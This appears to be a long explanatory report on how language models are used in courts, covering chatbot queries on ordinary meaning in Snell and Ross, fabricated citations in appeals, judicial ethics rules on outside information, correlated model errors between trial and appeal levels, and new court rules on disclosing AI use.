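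Recent models are less sensitive to how a question is worded. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of court tasks, found that the most capable models held up well when researchers reworded the questions, while weaker ones got much worse. In a 2026 follow-up to the insurance study, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 with reasoning turned on was fairly robust to changes in wording. If that holds across other kinds of dispute, the objection about wording will matter less, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

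### Do the answers measure how people use words?

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein describe an "epistemic gap" separate from the "reliability gap", meaning that a model's statement about a word does not necessarily measure how people understand it. Others can repeat the count from a survey or a corpus search, but nobody can trace a chatbot's statement to the uses of the word that supposedly support it.

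A chatbot's training text contains many uses of "landscaping", but also dictionary entries, textbooks and online arguments about the word. Waldon and colleagues suggest that a chatbot asked for a definition may well be imitating those. Its answer would then reflect what people write about the word, which can differ from how they use it.

The *Snell* opinion contains a hint of this that Newsom does not mention. Snell's brief quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's answer began with altering the "visible features of an area of land", and Bard's used the same phrase. The wording appears in many places, so this does not prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia. But the models' answers may have been a definition that one party had already given the court, rather than independent evidence from billions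 of words.

The developer's later training also affects the answer. The insurance study tested several models before and after instruction tuning, which is part of that training. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each version treated as covered under the plainest phrasing.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 80 | 0 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 59 |
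| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 39 | 131 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 70 | 53 |

Most people thought 84 of the claims were covered. Tuning moved some models closer to that number and others further away, although public usage of the words had not changed. The researchers chose these small or older models to test Newsom's argument that a huge amount of text is enough. The results count strongly against that argument, but they don't show how well a current commercial product would do.

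Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that models are poor authorities on language because private interests inevitably shape what they produce. Newsom had considered a narrower version, in which a company corrupts its model to win a case, and thought it unlikely because the damage to the product would outweigh the gain. His argument is persuasive about deliberate tampering, but the table shows that a company can also change how its model reads contracts without meaning to.

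The best test is to compare a model's answers with those of ordinary people. GPT-4 matched the majority in 83 percent of the insurance disputes, but only with the best-performing phrasing and after the researchers had used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. Treating every claim as covered would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. GPT-4's mistakes could be large. In one dispute, an artist filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17 percent of people did.

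Eric Martínez draws a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78 percent of his questions, which came from decided American cases, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Judges, lawyers and laypeople often disagreed, so he concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that judges should not rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

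Martínez's comparison is better, because a judge who doesn't ask a chatbot will still rely on something fallible. But his two percentages imply that GPT-4 agreed with laypeople less than 78 percent of the time on questions without a clear majority, which are the ones most likely to end up in court. The follow-up study found that GPT-5 diverged from people's judgments even when its answers were steady.

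Averages can also hide regional and older meanings. When Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", the answer mentioned only the sled, though in parts of the American South the word also means a knitted cap. Newsom also notes that people with little internet access contribute less to the training text. He knew of no way to restrict a chatbot to the usage of a particular year, such as 1964, which makes the method riskier for old statutes than for an insurance policy issued in 2017.

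### One word, two questions

In *Snell*, Newsom asked Bard, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" Bard's answer listed planting, patios and ponds, and mentioned retaining walls twice. Snell had built a retaining wall, so if a judge asked only this general question, Snell's lawyer could quote the answer as proof that the policy covered at least part of the job.

When asked "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?", Bard answered yes under a broad definition, which covers any change to the visible features of land, and no under a narrower one, limited to planting and maintaining vegetation. It concluded that the question was "a matter of opinion."

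The narrow definition did not appear in the first answer. A judge who stopped there would have thought the ordinary meaning was settled, although the same product gave two meanings in response to the second question. A judge who saw both answers could properly infer that both senses are plausible, and could confirm this in Wikipedia, whose definition is broad, and Merriam-Webster, whose definition centres on plants.

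The judge could not infer that most people use the broad sense, because neither answer is a count of how people use the word. The phrase "a matter of opinion" does not show that the word is ambiguous either. Ambiguity could affect the result, since American courts generally interpret an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favour. A survey that showed Snell's photographs and the policy to even thirty people, the number who judged each insurance dispute, would be better evidence on both points. Without one, the court would do better to look at the rest of the contract, as the Eleventh Circuit did when it relied on the application.

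### A hot car and an old Dodge

In a dispute in Washington, D.C., two judges worded their questions to a language model differently, and each got an answer that suited them. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. A judge convicted her of animal cruelty. Prosecutors had not proved how hot the car became, but they argued it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in those conditions. An animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine".

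In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals voted 2–1 to reverse a conviction for leaving a dog in a car because common sense could not stand in for missing evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions was harmful and got an emphatic yes. He then described an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, and got the answer that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought the contrast matched both common sense and the law.

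Judge John Howard III and Judge Vijay Shanker, who wrote the majority opinion, tried the method on another precedent. The court had once held that a jury could not infer that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 just because it ran and looked decent. They asked ChatGPT what a car like that would have been worth, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. If a confident answer showed common knowledge, the earlier case would have been decided the other way. Deahl responded by asking ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal cases. It replied that the car probably was, but that certainty depended on mileage and condition.

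Deahl's version fit the legal question better, because the jury had needed to be sure. But the example also shows that a few words from the legal standard can make a confident answer doubtful. Deahl himself acknowledged a deeper problem, which is that ChatGPT contains knowledge most people lack, such as the name of the forty-first element in the periodic table. Its answer about hot cars may therefore be true without showing that everyone knows it.

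Howard, in a separate concurrence, approved of how both colleagues had used the chatbot because neither had let it decide anything. His main concern was confidentiality. The court announces which judges will hear a case only a week beforehand, so a judge who uploads the briefs to a public chatbot earlier could reveal the panel. Uploading a draft opinion could reveal the result. The questions in *Ross* were too general to cause such a leak. They were also public, so the judges could argue about them.

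### What else may change in the law

Other uses of language models leave fewer traces and could affect more cases. One is reading AI summaries instead of opinions. American lawyers and judges already use AI for case summaries, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, and there is some evidence about what gets lost. In the *TriBench-Ko* test, the models' most common failure was omission, on which they averaged only 0.45 out of 1, followed by misapplying statutes.

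A summary of a court opinion can report the result correctly and still omit something more important. A short summary of *Deleon* might correctly say that the court upheld a longer sentence. It could easily leave out that two of the judges wanted to overturn the rule they were applying, which is what the next defendant's lawyer would most need to know. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of a related loss in interpretation, when a model settles on one reading of an unclear text and the reader never learns of the others. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but Bard's first answer fits its argument well.

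Drafts may also start to sound alike. The shared style that Cohen-Sasson detected in complaints is indirect evidence that this is already happening there. For judges' opinions it remains a prediction, though a reasonable one, since models tend to produce likely wording and a few companies supply most of the models. This would matter because a judge's own wording can show how the judge reached a view. In his chatty concurrence in *Snell*, for example, Newsom admits to a gut feeling, a false start and a question he later regretted asking. A smooth draft with the usual phrases could read the same whether the ruling was carefully considered or careless.

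Models may also repeat older readings of the law. The broad reading of "physically restrained" dates from 1994, and three decades of rulings and briefs have repeated it. If the full court overturned it tomorrow, the old rule would still dominate any collection of text for years. In Harvey's test, models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, so this already happens in model-written briefs. It could slow changes in the law, though that is only a prediction, and a search tool with an up-to-date citator should prevent the most obvious errors. The tool would help less with a precedent that is still valid but losing support, because nothing in the database marks it as doubtful.

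Finally, models may change which arguments courts consider. American courts normally decide only the points that the parties raise. A clerk who asks a model to analyse a case may get a new ground for the ruling, and the judge then has to ignore it or invite both sides to address it. No one has measured how often this happens. There is slightly more evidence that models could leave out good arguments, because in Harvey's test they also dropped some from earlier filings. Lawyers who let a model choose their arguments could lose the unusual ones first, particularly those that existing precedent rejects. Deleon made an argument that could not win under the Eleventh Circuit's precedents, but two of the judges who ruled against him wrote that he was right.

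## Can appeals still catch mistakes if every level uses similar tools?

Deleon's appeal let three more judges question a rule that the trial judge had to follow. An appeal can catch a mistake only if somebody objects to the ruling, the higher court has a record of the case and the trial judge's reasons, and at least one appellate judge sees what the trial judge missed. Language models affect all three conditions, some much more than others.

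### Most losers never appeal

An appeal costs money and takes months, many cases settle first, and some losing parties never took part in the case. Few defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond to the lawsuit, so hardly any will appeal, and judgments the court should have refused will stand whatever tools the appeal judges have.

Chatbots could make appeals cheaper to write, but the early examples are discouraging. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) describes the case of Karlen, a Missouri man who lost a dispute over unpaid wages and owed $311,313.70. He appealed without a lawyer, and 22 of the 24 cases cited in his brief did not exist. He blamed an online "consultant" whose fee was less than one percent of a lawyer's. The appeal court dismissed his appeal for this and other defects, so no appeal judge decided whether he had owed the money. It also ordered him to pay $10,000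 towards his opponent's legal fees. A Texas appeal court likewise refused to review an accused person's pretrial challenge because the brief was inadequate. Three of the five cases cited in the brief's argument were fictitious.

Lawyers waste their clients' appeals in the same way. In *Barber v. Morawa*, a Michigan malpractice case, the patient's lawyer relied on AI "in the trial court and again on appeal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court denied the patient a new trial and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's costs.

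Appeal judges evidently look up the cases that lawyers cite. But in all these examples they caught mistakes in the papers of the person appealing, which is easier than catching a model's mistake in the ruling under appeal.

### What the record leaves out

The trial record does not include a clerk's exchange with a chatbot. Chambers have always kept their discussions private so that judges can try out half-formed ideas on clerks, and the notes to *Rule 2.9* of the Maine Code of Judicial Conduct confirm that judges need not disclose their conversations with clerks. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that judges have no duty to disclose AI use for now, but that best practice is to track it in chambers. A log would help a judge answer questions later, but the parties can't read it, so they won't know what to ask.

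The appeal court depends on the written reasons. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), Massachusetts's highest court reasoned that writing them at the time of the decision also improves the judge's thinking. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects this ruling and many others on judges who copy text from the parties.

A judge can use a model to write a page of reasons without thinking the case through. The appeal court would then be reviewing an argument that did not lead to the decision. Judges could hide their real reasons before chatbots, as the mock war-crimes appeal suggests, but they or their clerks had to write the false ones themselves.

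### Does the ban on private fact-finding cover a chatbot?

A judge who learns facts privately creates a similar problem, because the losing side can't answer evidence that nobody disclosed. The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.9*, part of a model code that states adapt for their own judges, bars judges from investigating facts independently. They may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to "judicial notice", meaning facts so well known that nobody could reasonably dispute them. The official comments, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes with its version, extend the ban to electronic information.

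The association's ethics committee applied the rule to the internet in 2017, in Formal Opinion 478. Judges may search online for precedents the parties missed, but generally not for who did what, when or why, according to ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* The test, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*, is whether the information is "of factual consequence in determining the case". If it is, the parties must have a chance to challenge it. Even general background reading breaks the rule when a judge uses it to settle a fact that matters. Judges also may not have a clerk or intern do the search for them, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*. Montana and North Dakota are less strict and let judges study a specialised field in general terms, provided they don't apply what they learn to a specific case,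 according to the Judicial Conduct Reporter (2012).

The rule doesn't depend on whether the source is a search engine or a chatbot, so it very probably covers factual queries to a model. A judge who fills a gap in the prosecution's evidence by asking how hot a parked car gets on a 98-degree day is investigating facts. Judge Deahl's query about the dog in *Ross* is easier to defend, because he offered the answer as a sign of common knowledge. The early adopters who ask for a short primer before an expert testifies are close to breaking the rule. They comply if the primer only helps them follow the testimony, but not if they use it to decide which expert is correct.

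Legal questions are harder to classify. Asking a chatbot for precedents is ordinary research, but asking it who should win looks more like a consultation. Rule 2.9 treats court staff and outside legal experts differently, and a chatbot does a clerk's work but comes from outside the court. A judge may consult staff, as long as the judge tries to avoid hearing facts from outside the record and still decides personally. An outside legal expert may advise only in writing, after the judge has told the parties the expert's name and the subject, and the parties must be able to respond to the advice.

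The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* cautions that AI output "could arguably be viewed" as outside information that improperly enters the decision. The concern, according to Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, is that the parties have had no opportunity to rebut it. But a judge may read a treatise without telling anyone, and a chatbot's answer is arguably just another text. That argument is convincing for a general question, such as how courts decide who is an "insider" in bankruptcy, but much less so once the judge uploads the briefs and asks who should win, because no treatise discusses the pending case.

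The most sensible reading is that judges may freely ask a model general legal questions, but should notify the parties before asking it to assess their dispute, as they would before consulting an expert. Few ethics bodies have had to decide this question. Browning found only two judicial ethics opinions on AI by the spring of 2025.

The rule also requires a judge who accidentally receives an improper communication to tell the parties promptly and let them respond. Federal judges such as Wingate follow a separate code, but by this standard, replacing a faulty order and calling the errors clerical would not be enough. In practice, improper queries are hard to detect, and neither the parties nor an appeal court can object to one they don't know about.

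### Should a model's draft get the same deference as a lawyer's?

Judges signed text written by other people long before language models existed. According to *Unoriginal Sin* (2025), busy courts commonly adopt the winning party's submissions. Under the ruling in Phyllis Anderson's case, findings that a judge copies word for word still count as the court's own, and an appeal court may overturn them only for clear error.

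Read literally, this covers a model's draft as soon as the judge signs it. But appeal courts have not excused every kind of copying, as the decisions LLRX collects show.

| Case | What the trial judge did | What the appeal court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) | Announced the result and reasons, heard objections to the winner's draft, then rewrote it | Applied the ordinary clear-error test |
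| *Andre v. Bendix* (1985) | Adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, typing errors included | Agreed that the loser should have a new trial, because the findings were inadequate |
| *Machlett v. Techny* | Issued the winner's findings without reading them | Vacated the injunction |
| *Clifford v. Klein* (1983) | Asked the winner to write findings without giving any reasons | Vacated the judgment |
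| *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004) | Issued an opinion almost identical to the winner's draft | Held that *Anderson* did not excuse this |

In *Bright*, which concerned a whole legal opinion, the court said that judges may borrow findings of fact, but that an opinion should prove to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims". In the other cases, the courts looked for signs that the judge had thought about the dispute. The judge in *Andre* had made about 94 changes to the brief, which at least convinced the appeal court that he had read it. Several federal appeals courts take what the Ninth Circuit (1996) called a "middle-level approach", keeping the clear-error test but looking harder at the findings when the judge seems to have given them little personal attention.

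There are good arguments for reviewing a model's draft the same way as a lawyer's. The clear-error test compares a finding with the evidence, and a well-supported finding is no worse because a model wrote it. Unlike a lawyer, a model doesn't represent either party. Reviewing AI drafts more closely would also give judges a reason to hide that they used them.

The main argument against deferring to findings that a model has written from a transcript is that the usual reasons for deference don't apply. Appeal courts defer because the trial judge has experience and saw the witnesses, and because the parties have already put their effort into persuading that judge. The trial should therefore be the "main event", a phrase the Court quoted in the opinion on FindLaw.

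In Anderson's own case, the trial judge took the remark about Kincaid's new bride as sarcasm. The appeal judges, who had only the transcript, thought it proved that the committee had asked him about his wife. A model drafting from the transcript could easily have made the same mistake. If the trial judge had signed that draft, the finding would have looked plausible on paper, and the Supreme Court's own test would have protected it from reversal.

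The losing side also can't challenge a model's draft in advance, as the city challenged the lawyer's. A model's summary could be slanted toward either side, while a winning lawyer's draft predictably favors the lawyer's client.

The best compromise is probably for appeal courts to apply the clear-error test only when there are signs that the judge decided personally. LLRX gathers such signs from earlier rulings, including that the judge announced the result before anyone began drafting and cited evidence for each finding. If these signs are missing, the appeal court should send the case back for new findings, as Maine's highest court did in *Clifford*. Closer review of the facts by the appeal court would be a poor remedy, because its judges would be working from a transcript, much as the model does.

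### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Judicial ethics rules are meant to keep an appeal separate from the original decision. A judge may discuss a pending case with colleagues, but the comments to Rule 2.9 forbid discussing it with judges who could hear the appeal. No rule stops both courts from consulting the same model about a case, or different models that make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, the pairs matched 60 percent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent,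 compared with 13 percent for random choice.

The researchers found that models from the same company made matching mistakes more often, but in the first set this added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, as being one standard deviation more accurate than average, or better than roughly five models in six, added more than five points. A trial court and an appeal court that each bought one of the most accurate models, from different companies, would therefore have picked two of the models most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. A separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

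They also tested using one model to mark another's answers, much as a clerk does when asking a chatbot whether a ruling is right. The marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. An appeal court using an older tool than the lower court's could therefore doubt correct rulings.

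These questions test general knowledge, and few of them resemble an appeal. Some of the agreement among the best models may also come from correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. The 60 percent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often a second model fails where the first has failed.

The closest legal evidence is the coin-toss study, in which three models' answers matched each other much more often than they matched the real court's decisions. The judges were split in those cases, so an answer that differed from the court's was not always a mistake, but the models clearly shared leanings that the judges did not have.

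People also make the same mistakes as one another and as models. In the mock car accident case, many of the judges misread South Dakota's test in the same way as GPT-4o. A person reviewing a model's work is less likely to catch a misreading that also seems natural to them.

### A worked example

Shared mistakes and missing appeals do different kinds of damage, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose trial judges issue 1,000 rulings, 100 of which are wrong, and the losers appeal 10 of those. If appeal judges catch 70 percent of the mistakes that reach them, they correct 7. Now suppose that both levels use similar models, that half the mistakes are shared, and that appeal judges catch only 20 percent of the shared ones:

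corrected rulings = (5 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.2) = 4.5.

| Outcome for the 100 wrong rulings | No shared mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected on appeal | 7 | 4.5 |
| Wrongly upheld | 3 | 5.5 |
| Never appealed | 90 | 90 |

The appeal rate matters much more to the parties than shared mistakes do. Of every 100 people who wrongly lose, 90 never appeal, while shared mistakes deprive 2.5 of a correction. If 20 appealed instead of 10, the appeal court would correct 9 of the rulings even with shared mistakes, which is more than it would correct with 10 appeals and no shared mistakes.

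Shared mistakes matter more for precedent. An unappealed trial ruling binds only its own parties, but when an appeal court publishes its decision as precedent, the courts below must follow it. The number of wrong rulings the appeal court upholds rises from 3 to 5.5, and any of those decisions that misstate the law will govern later cases. Raising the appeal rate would not fix this, because with 20 appeals the court would wrongly uphold 11.

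Losers are probably less likely to appeal shared mistakes than other ones, though the example assumes they are equally likely to. A loser who asks a similar chatbot whether the judge got it wrong may be told no, and give up. The shared mistakes would then stay among the 90, and the appeal court would seem to be catching nearly everything.

### What appeal courts use

Appeal judges' use of models is poorly documented. Only six appeal judges answered the Northwestern survey, and the best evidence comes from judges who chose to publish what they did, such as Newsom and the three judges in *Ross*.

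The most substantial adoption is in Michigan. Learned Hand (2025), a company that sells AI to courts, announced in August 2025 that the state's Supreme Court had hired it to supply court staff with a legal reasoning tool. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, where researchers audited the default judgments, has since announced a partnership with the same company, according to an editor's note in Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*.

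A trial court and a state supreme court therefore have the same supplier. This doesn't yet threaten any appeal, because Los Angeles cases go to California's appeal courts and never to Michigan's. The worry in the worked example would become real if one state's courts all bought the same product. That is quite likely, because court systems often buy software centrally and one contract is cheaper than two. No published ruling seems to show both levels using the same model in a case.

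Appeal judges can copy too. *Unoriginal Sin* cites a 2003 report that lawyers had accused Florida appeal judges of copying the other side's briefs almost word for word into an opinion. Only a higher court can correct that, and most American supreme courts choose which cases to hear.

### Can better or different tools restore the check?

On appeal, the loser's brief shows the judges where to look for mistakes, and the winner's brief answers it. A model that would miss a misread precedent on its own may well catch the error when a brief quotes the passage that contradicts that reading. The 20 percent in the worked example could therefore be too low, at least where the loser has a good lawyer.

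Models may also help appeal courts find errors that people miss. Software like the Los Angeles tool could look for the evidence behind each finding in a ruling, which would have exposed the four missing declarations in the Mississippi order within minutes. It would also help with appeals from long trials, where three judges can't read every page of the record.

In the worked example, though, this kind of help has a limit. Even if a tool let appeal judges catch all 5 mistakes that were not shared, they would still catch only 1 of the shared ones. That makes 6 in all, fewer than the 7 they corrected when no mistakes were shared. To get back to 7, they would also have to catch at least two in five of the shared mistakes. It is therefore more important that the tool finds mistakes the trial court's tool would have missed than that it finds a large number.

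Courts could also vary their tools. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models and compare those from several companies on the same case. But the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that changing the supplier reduces the overlap only slightly. Changing how courts use the models is more promising. A clerk on appeal could read the cited cases before consulting a model, or ask it for the strongest argument against the ruling instead of whether the ruling is correct.

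Before buying a tool, an appeal court could test it on recent trial rulings that higher courts reversed, without showing it the reversals, and count how many of the errors it finds. In Michigan's pilot, users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases, according to the company. That comparison is a reasonable test of whether the tool can do a clerk's job, but a tool could score well by repeating the court's mistakes.

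## What must people who file documents now do?

Appeals correct few mistakes, so many courts now try to keep mistakes out of the documents people file. Some rely on the duties lawyers already have. Others require filers to vouch for their citations, disclose their use of AI, or avoid using it in certain documents. A court may do several of these at once.

### Relying on existing duties

Lawyers in England and Wales must not mislead the court, and citing an invented case breaks that duty whichever tool produced it. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, said that a court can respond by criticising the lawyer publicly, making the lawyer pay costs, referring the matter to a regulator or the police, or starting contempt proceedings. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, has since considered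 whether lawyers need further rules. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), proposed none for written arguments, provided that each document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

This approach covers every kind of error, including a misread precedent, and nobody has to define AI. But courts can enforce the duty only after someone notices a mistake. Most lawyers who file invented cases seem to believe the cases are real, so a duty not to mislead gives them little reason to check. The approach also does less to prevent errors by people without lawyers, who have no professional regulator.

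### Vouching for the citations

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves. If the statement is false, the judge must give the signer notice and a hearing, and can then reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order payment of the other side's costs.

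The court mainly wanted uniform rules. Several of the state's circuits, its regional trial courts, had written their own orders on AI. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026), for example, covered four counties. The chief justice called the result a "patchwork" and barred local courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or provide a local certificate. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) cancelled that circuit's AI order within days.

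The new clause doesn't mention AI, so it also covers a lawyer who copies a wrong citation from an old brief. It is stricter than the clause before it, because a signer vouches for the "good grounds" of a document only to the best of her knowledge, while her promise about citations is unqualified. Read literally, the clause gives no defence to a signer who honestly believed ChatGPT was right, though that belief could reduce the penalty.

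The scope of "accurately cited" is less clear. An invented case plainly breaks the rule, and a false quotation probably does. But in *United States v. Farris*, every case was real and the lawyer misdescribed what the courts had decided. A Florida judge might treat that as an inaccurate citation or only as a bad argument. The clause does not cover false statements about the evidence. Signers make the promise automatically when they file, so a litigant without a lawyer could make it without having read the rule.

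New York's Part 161 covers more than citations. It requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to make sure that everything they submit is accurate (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). It is much harder for a judge to check whether someone understood a chatbot than whether a case exists.

In Northern Ireland, a practice direction (a set of instructions from the senior judge) takes effect on 6 January 2027. It will require everyone in civil proceedings to independently verify material that AI helped to produce, and checking it with another AI system will not be enough, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. That is sensible, because different models often make the same mistakes, so a second chatbot may well confirm the first one's.

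### Disclosing the use of AI

In the federal courts of northern Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", under its own heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI wrote. Since May 2025, José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, has required lawyers and litigants who appear before him to identify the passages AI generated, the tool they used and how they used it. They must also certify that they checked every citation to the law or the case record. The requirement to check record citations matters because it would cover false accounts of the dispute itself, such as the concession that the lawyer in *Fletcher* wrongly attributed to her opponents.

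Disclosure shows the judge and the other side which documents need a closer look. It is most valuable when the opponent has no lawyer and nobody else is likely to look up the cases. But the Texas rule does not require anyone to check anything, and people can disclose only the AI use they know about. The English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case had apparently taken it from an AI answer in an internet search. Research databases and word processors now include AI too, so a careful lawyer may be unsure whether she has "used" it.

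The Civil Justice Council's working group similarly expected that lawyers would soon find it hard to say when they had used AI, and worried that declarations would lead to more questions and delays. The notice will also become less informative as AI use spreads, because a judge cannot use it to decide which briefs to check first if nearly every brief carries one. For lawyers who practise in many courts, a brief that satisfies the Texas rule might not satisfy Judge Arteaga.

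Some courts ask about AI only when they have a reason to. Since 1 September 2026, anyone presenting documents to Ireland's High Court or Court of Appeal must disclose the use of generative AI if the judge directs it, according to Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts*. Northern Ireland will give judges the same power, and Singapore's guidance lets a court ask filers to declare that they followed it. This avoids routine notices, but it depends on the judge becoming suspicious. A judge is more likely to ask about a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" than about a neat one with a single false quotation.

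### Keeping AI out of testimony

The Supreme Court of New South Wales went further in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024). Affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content. Lawyers may use AI in written arguments but must verify in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. A party needs the court's permission to use AI for an exhibit to a witness statement, and the court grants it only in exceptional cases.

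Ireland has a similar ban on AI-generated testimony. The Courts Service of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* sets out a declaration that witnesses must make, which rules out using generative AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" their evidence. The ban therefore covers rewording as well as invention. For example, a chatbot asked to tidy the sentence "I think he may have paid in March" might return "He paid in March", which reads better but removes the witness's doubt.

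This example shows why courts treat evidence and argument differently. The value of testimony depends on where it came from. The judge wants to know what the witness remembers and how sure she is, and nobody else can look that up. In English trials, her written statement usually replaces her own lawyer's questions, so its wording matters a great deal. A legal argument is as good as the statutes and precedents behind it, whoever thought of it, and both the opponent and the judge can read those. A lawyer is also responsible for the argument, and appeal courts correct errors of law more readily than errors of fact.

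In Phyllis Anderson's trial, the judge could take Auddie Boone's remark about the new bride as sarcasm. If a chatbot had reworded Boone's recollection as "I asked Mr Kincaid how his wife felt about the job", the judge might well have found that the committee treated the two candidates alike.

However, courts cannot easily enforce the ban. A witness can rehearse her story with a chatbot and then type it out herself. Unless someone keeps notes or a recording of the first interview, nobody can compare them with the final statement, as the Civil Justice Council's working group recognised. Lawyers also reworded witnesses' evidence long before chatbots, and declarations about AI do not cover this. The ban is hardest on people who write poorly, since a witness with a good solicitor can still get human help with her wording. AI transcription is generally acceptable, and the working group did not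 want to discourage machine translation for people who cannot afford a translator.

Other courts are writing rules quickly. In Australia, the Federal Court issued guidance in April 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria in May, and the County Court of Victoria a little later, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a direction that covers parties, lawyers and private experts. In Canada, the Ontario Courts' *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduced separate directions for civil and family cases.

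### The plan for England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council's working group, chaired by Sir Colin Birss, published its final report on 29 October 2026. Its 15 recommendations would keep the existing duties for argument and add declarations about AI use for evidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, and Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) give more detail.

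| Document | What the working group recommended |
|---|---|
| Statements of case and written arguments by lawyers | No declaration, because the lawyer remains responsible for accuracy |
| Statement by a witness of fact | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence its substance |
| Statement that a lawyer prepares and signs | No new rule, unless the lawyer is a witness of fact |
| Expert report | The expert declares any AI that generated or influenced its substance, with enough detail for others to test it |
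| Documents by litigants in person | Urgent work on guidance |

The group rejected a general duty for lawyers to name the tools they use. It had warned in its interim report that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto the tool. It also decided against requiring parties to ask permission to use AI. It wants the professional regulators to consider joint guidance and to include AI in lawyers' training.

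In February the group proposed that lawyers make the declaration about trial witness statements. The final report puts this duty on the witness, which suits the aim of hearing evidence in the witness's own words. But solicitors usually prepare these statements, and a witness may not know what her solicitor's software did to the notes of their meeting. A declaration from both would be safer. The word "influenced" could also be hard to apply. The group emphasised that the result matters, not the tool, so correcting a witness's spelling should be fine, but a chatbot that asks "Do you remember what he was wearing?" might influence the substance without writing any of the statement.

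Experts get more freedom to use AI because its output can be a legitimate part of their work, such as an analysis of thousands of documents. The opponent needs to know about it to challenge the method. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20 percent said they had used AI in that role. In the American case *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert who drafted his report with AI accidentally gave the court false information.

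These recommendations do not bind anyone yet. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules now has to consider them, according to Keers (*Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*). One judge has already told expert witnesses to be transparent about using AI, in line with the report (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

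### Why an American rule on machine evidence stalled

Disclosing AI use helps an opponent only if there is someone to question about it. Suppose a record company asks a program whether one song copies another and offers the printout as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a human expert with the same opinion would first have to satisfy the judge that she had enough facts and had used reliable methods. The other side could then cross-examine her. Because Rule 702 applies to witnesses, the company might try to avoid it by offering the printout without one.

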